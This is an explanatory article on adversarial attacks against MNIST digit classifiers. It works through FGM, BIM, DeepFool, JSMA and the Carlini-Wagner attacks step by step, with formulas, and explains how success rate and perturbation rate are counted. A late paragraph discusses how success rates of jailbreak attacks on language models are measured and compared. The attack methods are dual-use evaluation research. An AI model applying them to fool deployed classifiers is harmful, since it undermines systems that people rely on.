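# Attack success rate, perturbation rate and perturbation degree: three measures of adversarial attacks on MNIST

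## What is an adversarial attack on a digit classifier, and what do the three measures describe?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier alters an image slightly so that the classifier mislabels it, while a person should still see what the image originally showed. An altered image that has this effect is called an adversarial example. Many early papers on these attacks ran their tests on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. Three measures of an attack on MNIST are its attack success rate, perturbation rate and perturbation degree, which *ASP* (Yu, Dong and Chen, 2018) reports together.

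An attack works because it computes which pixels to change and in which direction. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples much more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

### MNIST and its pixels

*The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes a training set of 60,000 images and a test set of 10,000. A classifier learns from the training images, and researchers usually attack it on the test images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology collected the digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students. LeCun and colleagues shrank each black-and-white original to fit a 20-by-20-pixel box, which produced grey levels along the edges of the strokes, and centred it in a 28-by-28-pixel frame. They warn that the first 5,000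 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so an experiment on only the first thousand does not use a typical sample.

Each image therefore has 784 pixels. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255 (full ink), and most papers on attacks divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. One grey level is then about 0.004. The colours used for display don't affect these numbers. The file description calls 0 white, but most software displays it as black, so MNIST digits usually appear white on a black background.

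Two statistics of these pixels matter for calculating how much an attack has changed an image. One is the mean pixel value, about 0.13. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (2022) gives 0.1307. The Machine Learning Mastery tutorial *How to Evaluate Pixel Scaling Methods for Image Classification* gives means on the 0 to 255 scale that convert to 0.1307 for the training set and 0.1325 for the test set. The pixel values of an average test image therefore add up to about 104, out of a possible 784.

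The other is the share of pixels that are pure background, about 81%. *Spatially-sparse convolutional neural networks* (2014) counts 150 non-zero pixels in the average MNIST picture, or 19.1% of 784, which leaves 80.9% at exactly zero. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023) reports a "sparsity" of 0.813 for the whole dataset. The paper's formula would give the share of non-zero pixels, but 0.813 only makes sense as the share of zeros, and the accompanying text describes it that way too.

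Together, the two statistics show that a fifth of an image's pixels hold all its brightness, and that those pixels have an average value of roughly 0.7. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call MNIST images essentially binary, because each pixel records either ink or no ink. They conclude that a classifier should tolerate quite large changes to these images, since a pixel can move by 0.25 and still be clearly ink or background.

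### Measuring the change to an image

Write x for the original image, a list of 784 numbers, and x′ for the altered one. The perturbation is the difference between them, pixel by pixel:

δ = x′ − x

An attack can compute pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1. Clipping sets any such value to the nearest end of the range, and δ is the difference between the clipped image and the original. For example, if an attack subtracts 0.25 from a background pixel with value 0, clipping sets the result back to 0, so the pixel's entry in δ is 0.

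Several distance measures reduce the 784 entries of δ to a single number. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists L0, L2 and L∞ as the widely used ones. Perturbation degree depends on L1, which belongs to the same family.

- The L0 distance is the number of pixels that changed, by whatever amount.
- The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ₇₈₄|. Absolute values are necessary because otherwise a brightened pixel would cancel a darkened one.
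- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change: square every entry, add the squares and take the square root.
- The L∞ distance is the largest absolute change to any one pixel.

An image of three pixels is enough to show how they differ. Let x = (0, 0.5, 1), and consider three ways of altering it:

| Altered image x′ | Perturbation δ | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.5, 1) | (0.7, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.7 |
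| (0.3, 0.5, 0.6) | (0.3, 0, −0.4) | 2 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| (0.2, 0.7, 0.7) | (0.2, 0.2, −0.3) | 3 | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.3 |

In the middle row, for instance, L2 is the square root of 0.09 + 0.16, which is 0.5. The total change is the same in every row, but as it spreads over more pixels, L0 rises while L2 and L∞ fall. Which perturbation is smallest therefore depends on the distance used. The reported size also depends on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner use a scale from 0 to 1, whereas Kurakin and colleagues use 0 to 255, where a change of 16 corresponds to about 0.06 on the 0-to-1 scale.

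### How three attacks work

A digit classifier takes an image's 784 pixel values and returns a score for each of the ten digits. Its label is the digit with the highest score. This works well on unaltered images. For example, *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) attacked a small convolutional network, a standard type for images, that mislabelled only 1% of the MNIST test set.

Two of the attacks below rely on the classifier's loss, written J(x, y), which is lower when the classifier gives label y a higher probability. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the classifier's weights, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and raises the loss by changing the pixels. To choose those changes, the attacker uses the gradient of the loss, ∇ₓJ, a list of 784 numbers that give how fast the loss rises as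 each pixel gets brighter. Computing the gradient directly requires full access to the classifier, which Carlini and Wagner assume. An attacker without this access can build a substitute model and attack that, because adversarial examples for one model often fool another.

A toy classifier makes the steps concrete. Suppose that it sorts three-pixel images into "3" and "7" by computing

f(x) = −2x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − 1.6

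and that it answers "3" when f is positive and "7" when f is negative. For x = (0, 0.5, 1) the result is 0.9, so the answer is "3", and let that be correct. The attacker wants f below zero. Brightening the first pixel lowers f, and so does darkening the second or the third, so the signs of the loss gradient are (+, −, −).

#### FGM: one step

The fast gradient method (FGM) goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, who called it the fast gradient sign method. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, dropped the word "sign" because its version also works with distances other than L∞. The original form is

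x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

where y is the true label and ε is the perturbation budget, the most that any pixel may change. The attacker computes the gradient once, discards everything about it except the signs, moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. On the toy classifier with ε = 0.25, x′ is (0.25, 0.25, 0.75) and f falls from 0.9 to −0.35. The label is now "7".

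Such a crude step defeats a good classifier, according to Goodfellow and colleagues, because it changes so many pixels at once. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixels whose weights have average size m, then moving every pixel by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels and ε = 0.25, the shift is 196m, the same as changing 196 pixels of average weight from no ink to full ink. Clipping reduces this figure on MNIST, since a background pixel cannot get any darker. Random noise of the same size has little effect because some of its changes raise the score and others lower it, so they mostly cancel. Neural networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that they behave enough like weighted sums for the same attack to work.

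The MNIST results fit that account. For a linear classifier that separates 3s from 7s, the sign step is exactly the worst perturbation within the budget, and at ε = 0.25 it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A shallow softmax classifier for all ten digits reached an error rate of 99.9% under attack. A maxout network, a deeper model, mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in those wrong labels.

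#### BIM: many small steps

The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin and colleagues repeats the sign step with a smaller step size α:

1. Start from the original image.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every pixel by α along its sign.
3. Clip each pixel so that it stays within ε of its original value and inside the valid range.
4. Return to step 2, for a number of steps fixed in advance.

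With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.25, a pixel that starts at 0.5 and always moves upward goes to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.75, where it stays. Kurakin and colleagues moved pixels by one grey level per step. For a budget of 16 levels, their rule gives 20 steps, four more than the minimum needed to reach the edge of the budget.

On the toy classifier, BIM does no better than FGM. The gradient has the same signs everywhere, so three steps end at (0.25, 0.25, 0.75), the same point FGM reached. BIM has an advantage when the classifier is curved. A gradient describes the loss only near the point where it was computed, and a long step can go beyond that region. BIM computes a new gradient after each short step. If the gradient's sign for a pixel flips, the pixel moves back toward its starting value, so BIM often leaves part of the budget unused. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Kurakin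 and colleagues found that BIM fooled the classifier more often than the single step at budgets below 48 grey levels, and with finer perturbations. Beyond that, BIM stopped improving, while the single step kept lowering accuracy by badly degrading the image.

#### DeepFool: to the nearest boundary

DeepFool has no ε. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set out to find the smallest perturbation, in L2 distance, that changes the label at all. For a linear classifier with two classes there is an exact answer. The boundary between the classes is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way to it is a straight line at right angles:

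δ = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

Here w is the list of weights and ‖w‖² is the sum of their squares. In the toy case w = (−2, 1, 2), the squares sum to 9 and f(x) = 0.9, so δ = −0.1 × (−2, 1, 2) = (0.2, −0.1, −0.2). The altered image (0.2, 0.4, 0.8) gives f = 0, which puts it on the boundary but not yet across it. The method therefore lengthens the perturbation by 2%, which lowers f to −0.018 and changes the label to "7".

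A real digit classifier has ten classes and curved boundaries, and DeepFool deals with both by approximation:

1. At the current image, replace the classifier by its linear approximation.
2. For each of the nine other digits, compute the distance to the boundary with that digit.
3. Step to the nearest of these boundaries.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

The perturbation is the sum of all the steps, again with the small overshoot. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concede that the procedure is greedy and may miss the true minimum, though they believe it comes close. Their loop also doesn't keep pixels between 0 and 1, so the perturbation left after clipping can differ from the one the algorithm computed.

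In the DeepFool paper's tests on a convolutional MNIST network, the average DeepFool perturbation had an L2 length one fifth that of the image. The fast gradient sign method, using the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90% of the images, produced a perturbation as long as the image. The comparison favours DeepFool somewhat, because DeepFool minimises L2 distance and the sign method is built for L∞. On the toy classifier, each attack does slightly better on the distance it is designed for. The sign method needs ε = 0.18 to reach the boundary, which gives an L2 distance of 0.31 against DeepFool's 0.30, but a largest single change of 0.18 against DeepFool's 0.20. The fivefold gap on the real network is probably too wide for the choice of distance alone to explain.

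### What the attacker fixes, and what counts as success

*AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, distinguishes fixed-budget attacks from minimum-perturbation attacks by what they optimise. FGM and BIM are fixed-budget attacks, which make the classifier as wrong as they can while keeping the size of the perturbation under a limit. The experimenter chooses that limit, ε, and measures the share of images that end up mislabelled. DeepFool is a minimum-perturbation attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that makes the label wrong. It runs until the label changes, and the experimenter then measures the size of the perturbation. Some images attacked with FGM or BIM are not adversarial examples, because neither attack checks the label before it ends. Kurakin and colleagues stress that none of their methods guarantees an error.

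Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. In the forms above, all three are untargeted, so an attack on a 3 succeeds if the classifier labels it as any other digit. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one chosen label, such as 8. The gradient methods need only a small change to become targeted. The attacker replaces the true label in the loss with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the target (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) states that DeepFool has no targeted variant.

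Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, and the difficulty depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner therefore report three cases: a target picked at random from the wrong labels, the easiest target for each image, and the hardest. Kurakin and colleagues consider untargeted attacks sufficient for MNIST, because it has few classes and any misclassification is a clear error. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack may only make the classifier mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

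### The three measures

Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong or, in a targeted attack, assigns to the chosen class. Perturbation rate is the share of the image's 784 pixels that the attack changes, or the L0 distance divided by 784. Perturbation degree measures how much the attack changes the image overall. It is the sum of the absolute changes in pixel values (the L1 distance) divided by a reference total.

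## How is attack success rate counted?

Attack success rate is a fraction, so it depends on which outcomes count as a success and which images go into the total. Papers differ on both, often without stating their choices. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Li, 2018) calls success rate the most direct criterion for judging an attack but gives no formula.

### Two formulas

The all-images formula, which Yu and colleagues use, is 1 minus the classifier's accuracy on the attacked images:

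success rate = 1 − (attacked images labelled correctly) / (all attacked images)

The originally-correct formula leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before anyone touched them. Qian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Spot Evasion Attacks*, use it in a study of licence-plate recognition:

success rate = (images labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it) / (images labelled correctly before the attack)

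The two formulas give different scores even for an attack that returns every image unchanged. The MNIST network of Yu and colleagues has a clean accuracy of 99.2%, so this attack scores 0.8% by the all-images formula and 0% by the originally-correct one. The same paper also tests a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, where clean accuracy is only 85% and the same attack scores 15% by the all-images formula.

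For attacks that do something, the gap is smaller. Let a be the clean accuracy and s the success rate by the originally-correct formula, and suppose that images the classifier already got wrong stay wrong. The all-images rate is then a·s + (1 − a), which exceeds s by

(1 − a) × (1 − s)

The gap between the two formulas shrinks as an attack succeeds more often, and reaches zero for a perfect attack. The 92.4% that Yu and colleagues report for FGM on MNIST would be 92.3% by the originally-correct formula. On their CIFAR-10 network, an all-images rate of 85% would become 82.4%, and a rate of 50% would become 41.2%. The choice of formula hardly matters on MNIST, where almost any network classifies about 99% of images correctly, but it can change a comparison on harder images.

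The assumption that misclassified images stay misclassified doesn't always hold. If the classifier already mistakes a 4 for a 9, DeepFool, which only aims to change the label, may move the image across the boundary to "4". The all-images formula counts that as a failure, and the originally-correct formula ignores the image. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers use another convention, which would count it as a success because they accept any altered image that the classifier labels differently from the original. Accidental corrections may partly explain why the strongest attacks in the paper by Yu and colleagues stop near 99%, since their network misclassified about 1% of the images before any attack.

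Both formulas are common. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples and treats the result as equivalent to accuracy under attack, but from the attacker's side. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides by the number of images that the classifier originally got right. Many experimenters discard misclassified images before they start, which makes the two formulas agree. Qian and colleagues did the same and attacked 60 character images, all of which their network had read correctly.

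Discarding images complicates comparisons between classifiers, because each classifier is then tested on a different set. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, compared 18 ImageNet classifiers with clean accuracies from 41.5% to 82.7%. They excluded each model's own errors from a common pool of 1,000 images, then repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 models classified correctly. The results were consistent, so the different sets had not distorted this comparison.

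### How the attacker's goal changes the count

A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier outputs the digit the attacker chose, so its success rate can't be calculated as 1 minus accuracy. That formula would also count a 3 that the attacker wanted read as an 8 but the classifier read as a 5. The classifier's own mistakes add very little to a targeted rate. If clean accuracy is 99.2% and errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, an attack that changes nothing and picks its targets at random has a success rate of about 0.1%.

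A single paper can use both counts. Qian and colleagues try to get each image misread as a chosen character, but they count any misreading as a success and report the rate for the chosen character separately. That second rate depends on the target. In one setting, their attack got nine of ten images of the letter C misread as an E, but only two of the ten misread as an A. They recommend picking the easiest target for each character.

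The three cases that Carlini and Wagner report give very different rates on MNIST, where each image has nine wrong labels:

| Choice of target | An image counts as fooled if the attack can produce | Fast gradient sign method on MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | at least one of the nine wrong labels | 100% |
| Average case | one wrong label picked at random | 42% |
| Worst case | all nine wrong labels | 0% |

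All three figures describe one attack on one network, and they are roughly what simple probability would predict. If each target were an independent trial with a 42% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed for 99.3% of images, and all nine would succeed for 0.04%. Real targets aren't independent, since an image near one boundary may be near others, but the calculation shows how much the counting rule alone can change the success rate.

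The best case comes closest to an untargeted attack, which Carlini and Wagner describe as a faster and often less accurate way of trying every target and keeping the closest result. Like the all-images formula, the best case counts the classifier's own errors as successes. Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, as theirs was on CIFAR-10, a best-case attack needs no change for the other 20%. They therefore kept only correctly classified images in their ImageNet test. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 they used the first 1,000 test images without that filter, so their MNIST sample comes entirely from the cleaner half of the test set.

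### Several attempts at one image

A best-case attack has nine chances at each image and needs only one to work. Running several different attacks on a classifier also gives each image several chances to be fooled. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, objects to the common practice of listing the error rate for each attack and taking the highest. If a hundred attacks each fool a different 1% of the images, the highest rate is 1%, although every image has an adversarial example. Goodfellow proposes counting an image as fooled if any attack fools it, and then averaging over the images. Carlini and colleagues recommend the same, but add that in practice the strongest single attack often comes close to the combined result.

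The combined count measures the classifier's weakness, but it cannot be used to rank the individual attacks. A ranking is fair only if each attack had the same number of attempts.

Research on language models has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Attacks there try to make a model comply with harmful requests, and the success rate is the share of requests for which they succeed. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of these rates don't support the conclusions drawn from them. One compares a rate of 89% for one method with 31% for another, although the first is based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the second on a single response. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent a model the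 unaltered requests from another study 50 times each, 83% of them succeeded at least once, close to the 88% that the study reported for its best attack. Rates also depend on the judge, often another model, that decides whether a response counts as harmful. If a judge with 80% accuracy makes different kinds of errors on two models, it can turn a true rate of 50% for both into 46% for one and 60% for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them validly, and that significance tests alone cannot establish this. Judging is much less of a problem for attacks on MNIST, because every digit comes with a known label.

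### Sampling error

A success rate measured on some images is an estimate of the rate on digits of that kind in general. If the rate is p and the experimenter drew n images at random, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the true rate lies within about two standard errors of the measured one in 95% of such experiments. For a rate of 92.4%, p(1 − p) is 0.0702. On 1,000 images the standard error is 0.84 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 90.8% to 94.0%. On the full test set of 10,000 images it is 0.26 points, and the interval shrinks to between 91.9% and 92.9%. Ten times as many images make the estimate only about three times as precise.

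Yu and colleagues don't state how many images they used to calculate their success rates, although they timed the attacks on 1,000. Elsewhere in the paper, they give the network's accuracy under FGM as 7.2% and 7.38%, which correspond to success rates of 92.8% and 92.6%. Differences this small could easily arise between separate samples of 1,000 images. If every figure came from the full test set, sampling couldn't explain the differences, and they would have to come from different settings or a retrained network.

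Chance affects the rate much more in small experiments. Qian and colleagues' best rate, 93.33%, is 56 images out of 60. The 95% Wilson interval for that result, which suits small samples and extreme rates, runs from about 84% to 97%.

Whether success rates of 99.0% and 98.9% reflect a real difference between two attacks depends on the images used. If each attack were tested on its own random sample, a gap of 0.1 points would need about 80,000 images per attack to pass the usual 5% significance threshold, but MNIST has only 10,000 test images.

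Running both attacks on the same images helps, because difficult images then affect both rates alike. But on 1,000 images, rates of 99.0% and 98.9% differ by a single image, too few for any test to distinguish the attacks. On 10,000 images, one attack fails on 100 and the other on 110. A paired test (McNemar's test) uses only the images on which exactly one attack succeeds. For a difference of ten to pass the threshold, there can be at most about 20 such images, split 15 to 5, so the attacks would have to share at least 95 failures. Without results for individual images, a reader should treat 99.0% and 98.9% as a tie.

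This calculation accounts only for the choice of images. A network of the same design, retrained from a different random start, may be easier or harder to attack, and testing on more images won't show this difference.

### Why the rate needs a budget

Carlini and colleagues observe that any attack that may change an image without limit should eventually reach a 100% success rate, if only by replacing the image with one of another class. According to their paper, the median L2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9. With an L2 budget of 9, an attacker could swap more than half of the digits for real images of other digits. The success rate would count these swaps because it depends only on the label, even though they are not adversarial examples, since a person would see the new digit too.

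A cruder attack with an L∞ budget of 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey square. The classifier then gives every image the same label, which is right about a tenth of the time because the ten classes are roughly equal in size. The attack therefore has a success rate of about 90% without any knowledge of the classifier, only slightly below FGM's 92.4%.

Below such extremes, the rate depends heavily on the budget. An attack usually starts to work on a given image at some threshold ε, which was 0.18 for the sign method on the toy classifier above. The success rate at a budget ε is then the share of images whose threshold is ε or lower, so it rises as ε grows. Qian and colleagues added a 7-by-7-pixel spot to each character and varied its brightness on a scale of 0 to 255. On the same 60 images, the success rate was 23% at a brightness of 50 and 93% at 255.

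According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), an image attack may do well at one value of ε and poorly at another, so comparing attacks by their success rates at a single budget supports only a narrow conclusion. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* makes the same objection and plots the rate against the budget instead. *Evaluating the Evaluators* also notes that papers use incompatible criteria, with some reporting success at a fixed budget and others the median perturbation size.

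The second criterion suits minimum-perturbation attacks such as DeepFool, which have no budget. These attacks are expected to succeed nearly 100% of the time, so Carlini and colleagues advise reporting the mean or median distance instead. Carlini and Wagner count an attack as successful however much it changed the image, and report the average distance next to the success rate. To get a meaningful success rate for DeepFool, an experimenter can choose a distance threshold afterwards, state it, and count every adversarial example beyond it as a failure.

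### Why a low rate may mean a weak attack

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but an attack can also fail when one exists, because the method and settings used didn't find it. Success rate is therefore a lower limit on the share of images an attacker could get the classifier to mislabel, and the true share may be much higher.

In the table of target choices, for example, the fast gradient sign method reached a random target for only 42% of the MNIST images, even though Carlini and Wagner let it use whatever ε worked. Their own attacks reached the target for 100% of the images on the same network. The fast gradient sign method's failures on the other 58% therefore came from its own limitations and don't measure the network's resistance.

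Defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect classifiers, had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner found that it makes the network's internal scores about a hundred times larger. This pushes the output probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient rounds to zero in ordinary computer arithmetic, leaving gradient-based attacks with no direction to follow. Their own attacks avoided the problem and succeeded on every image. The average L2 distance needed to reach a random target on MNIST had risen only from 1.76 to 2.2, so distillation had made the network only slightly harder to fool, despite the earlier 0.5% success rate. Carlini and colleagues call this kind of failure gradient masking.

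A success rate can also be low because the experimenter set a harder task. Su and colleagues ran an attack that had to make the target class win by a wide margin in the network's raw scores. The attack's success rate was close to zero on one small network, yet that network was among the most vulnerable of the 18 when measured by the size of the perturbation needed. Networks produce scores on different scales, so the same margin can be easy to reach on one network and almost impossible on another.

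Carlini and colleagues suggest several checks before anyone reads a low rate as a sign of robustness:

- The success rate should never fall when the budget rises.
- An attack with many steps should do better than an attack with one.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the rate any further.
- Random noise, and attacks that don't use the gradient, should do worse than attacks that do.
- With an unlimited budget, the rate should reach 100%.

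Su and colleagues found an attack that failed the budget check. On ImageNet classifiers, the targeted form of the fast gradient sign method had a success rate below 3% at every setting, and it succeeded less often with a larger ε. They took this to confirm that the attack is weak, and iterative attacks did succeed on the same models. Passing every check still doesn't prove that a defence is robust, and Carlini and colleagues warn that there are probably completely ineffective defences that would pass their whole list.

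## How is perturbation rate calculated, and what makes it high or low?

Perturbation rate is the L0 distance between the original image and the altered one, divided by the number of pixels:

perturbation rate = (number of pixels where x′ differs from x) / 784

Each changed pixel adds about 0.13 percentage points to the perturbation rate, so an attack that changes 32 pixels of a digit has a rate of 4.1%. Papers usually give the mean or median rate over many images.

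The perturbation rate depends mostly on the type of attack. Sparse attacks change few pixels, often by a lot, and the better ones have rates of only a few per cent on MNIST. FGM, BIM and DeepFool are dense attacks, which change most of the image, usually by small amounts. None of the three is designed to limit the number of changed pixels.

### JSMA: choosing pixels in pairs

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) used the same measure under the name "distortion". It introduced an attack designed to keep distortion low, now known as the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA).

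JSMA is a targeted attack. Suppose that it has to make a network read a 3 as an 8. FGM needs only the gradient of the loss, but JSMA computes a separate gradient for each of the network's ten outputs. The result is a table of 10 × 784 slopes, the Jacobian, which gives how fast each digit's score changes as each pixel gets brighter. A useful pixel raises the score for 8 and lowers the other nine scores taken together. Very few pixels do both, so JSMA looks at pairs, in which one pixel can make up for a flaw in the other. For each pair it computes two sums:

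- α is the slope of the target's score, added up over the two pixels.
- β is the slope of the other nine scores, added up over the same two pixels.

A pair qualifies only if α is positive and β is negative, and the attack takes the qualifying pair with the largest −αβ. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a slope of 5 for the target score and 0.1 for the other scores, and a second pixel has slopes of −0.5 and −6. The first pixel fails on its own because it slightly raises the other scores, and the second fails because it lowers the target score. Their slopes add up to α = 4.5 and β = −5.9, so the pair qualifies, with −αβ at about 26.6.

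The whole attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the slopes at the current image.
2. Find the best pair among the pixels not yet used. At the start there are 306,936 pairs to compare.
3. Set both pixels to full brightness and take them out of the search.
4. Stop if the network now outputs the target digit, or if the number of changed pixels has reached a cap. Otherwise, return to step 1.

JSMA gets its low perturbation rate by setting each pixel it alters to full brightness, the largest possible change. When Papernot and colleagues used smaller steps, the attack had to alter more pixels.

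Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on 30,000 MNIST images, 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. They tried to turn every image into each of the nine other digits, for a total of 270,000 attempts. They set the cap at 14.5%, which allows changes to 56 pairs of pixels, or 112 pixels, because a higher cap hardly raised the success rate. The attack succeeded in 97.10% of attempts, and a successful attempt changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784.

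The number of pixels changed varied widely around that average. In a set of 90 examples, one for each combination of original and target digit, distortion ranged from 0.26% (2 pixels) to 13.78% (108 pixels). The digit 1 required the most distortion as a target. This may be because the attack can only add ink, and a 1 has less ink than any other digit.

### Which attempts go into the average

Papernot and colleagues also report that distortion averaged 4.44% over all 270,000 attempts, including failures, compared with 4.02% over successful attempts alone. They explain that a failed attempt reaches the cap before it stops. This accounts for most of the gap but apparently not all of it. If 2.9% of attempts changed 112 pixels each and the rest averaged 4.02%, the overall mean would be about 4.3%. Counting each failure as an unchanged image would give 3.9%.

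These differences are small because JSMA rarely failed. The choice matters much more for a weaker attack. Papernot and colleagues also ran 9,000 attempts with a version of JSMA that darkens pixels instead of brightening them. It succeeded only 64.7% of the time, yet its average distortion was lower, at 3.62%. That average covers only the successful attempts, which were probably the easier ones. If every failed attempt had reached a cap of 112 pixels, the average over all attempts would have been about 7.4%. A paper that reports a perturbation rate therefore needs to state whether the rate includes failed attempts and, if so, how they are counted.

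The median can account for failed attempts. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) treats the L0 distance of a failed attempt as infinite and reports the median over all test images. Every failure then counts against the attack, and the median stays finite as long as the attack succeeds on more than half of the images.

### Better searches need fewer pixels

JSMA never reverses a choice. A pixel that seemed useful early on stays at full brightness even if later pixels make it unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner start from the other end, with every pixel available, and remove the ones that the attack can do without:

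1. Run an attack that minimises L2 distance, which usually changes many pixels.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the slope of the attack's objective. The product estimates how much that pixel contributed to the wrong label.
3. Return the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value, and bar the attack from changing it again.
4. Repeat with the remaining pixels until the L2 attack fails. The last set that worked is the result.

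Carlini and Wagner tried a simpler rule for step 3, which was to remove the pixel that changed least. This rule left 1.5 times as many changed pixels, so the size of a pixel's change does not reliably predict its effect on the label.

They compared their attack with two variants of JSMA on the same MNIST network. JSMA-Z uses the slopes of the network's raw scores, and JSMA-F uses the slopes of its final probabilities. The table gives the mean number of changed pixels over successful attempts, with the perturbation rate in brackets. As before, the best case uses the easiest target digit for each image, the average case uses a random one, and the worst case uses the hardest.

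| Attack | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack | 8.5 (1.1%) | 16 (2.0%) | 33 (4.2%) |
| JSMA-F | 17 (2.2%) | 45 (5.7%) | 100 (12.8%) |
| JSMA-Z | 20 (2.6%) | 56 (7.1%) | 180 (23.0%) |

All of these attacks succeeded on every image, except that JSMA-Z reached the hardest target on only 98% of them. For a random target, JSMA-Z changed 3.5 times as many pixels as Carlini and Wagner's attack. Both used the same network and images, so the difference comes from how they search. The choice of target matters even more, since the hardest target requires changing about four times as many pixels as the easiest one for Carlini and Wagner's attack, six times as many for JSMA-F and nine times as many for JSMA-Z.

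Papernot and colleagues report an average of 32 pixels for JSMA, well below the 56 here. The two figures come from different networks, and Carlini and Wagner set no cap on the number of pixels.

Attacks that use less computation usually change more pixels. Yu and colleagues designed their attack, ASP, for speed. It ranks the pixels in advance for each combination of original and target digit, so it needs no gradient for the image under attack. The experimenter sets the perturbation rate beforehand, and Yu and colleagues chose 21.7%, or 170 pixels, after testing how the rate affected success. At that setting 98.6% of the attacks worked, and for the rest ASP changed ten more pixels at a time. ASP probably needs so many more pixels than a search on the individual image because it uses one ranking for all 3s with the same target, which can't fit each handwritten 3 closely.

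### Other names and other denominators

*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a measure called "degree of change". It divides the size of the perturbation by the size of the original image, both measured with the same distance (L0, L2 or L∞), and averages the result over the images. With L0, this is the same as the perturbation rate. In the paper's example, an attack changes 30 pixels of a 28-by-28 image, so the degree of change is 30/784 = 0.038.

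Their printed formula instead divides by the image's L0 size, which is its number of non-zero pixels. An average MNIST digit has about 150, so changing 30 pixels would give a rate of 0.20. A dense attack could even exceed 100%, because it can change far more pixels than are non-zero in the original image. Anyone comparing L0 figures from different papers should check whether the denominator counts all pixels or only non-zero ones.

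The perturbation rate of a colour image depends on whether pixels or colour values are counted. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels but 3,072 values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs, whereas JSMA counts each value separately. If an attack changes one colour value in each of 30 pixels, its rate is 2.9% by the first method and 1.0% by the second. Carlini and Wagner don't consider the second method meaningful, but they used both to compare their attack fairly with JSMA. MNIST images are greyscale, so both methods give the same rate.

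Image size also affects the rate, so a lower rate on larger images doesn't necessarily mean a smaller perturbation. To reach a random target class, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack changed 16 pixels on MNIST and 410 on ImageNet. Each ImageNet image had 89,401 pixels, so the rate fell from 2.0% to 0.46% even though the attack changed about 26 times as many pixels.

In research on text, "perturbation rate" often means the share of words or tokens that an attack changes.

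### Why dense attacks change less than 100% of the pixels

Clipping lowers FGM's perturbation rate, which would otherwise probably be close to 100% because FGM adds or subtracts ε at every pixel where the gradient isn't zero. If the attack pushes a black pixel down or a fully white pixel up, clipping keeps the pixel at its original value, so it counts as unchanged.

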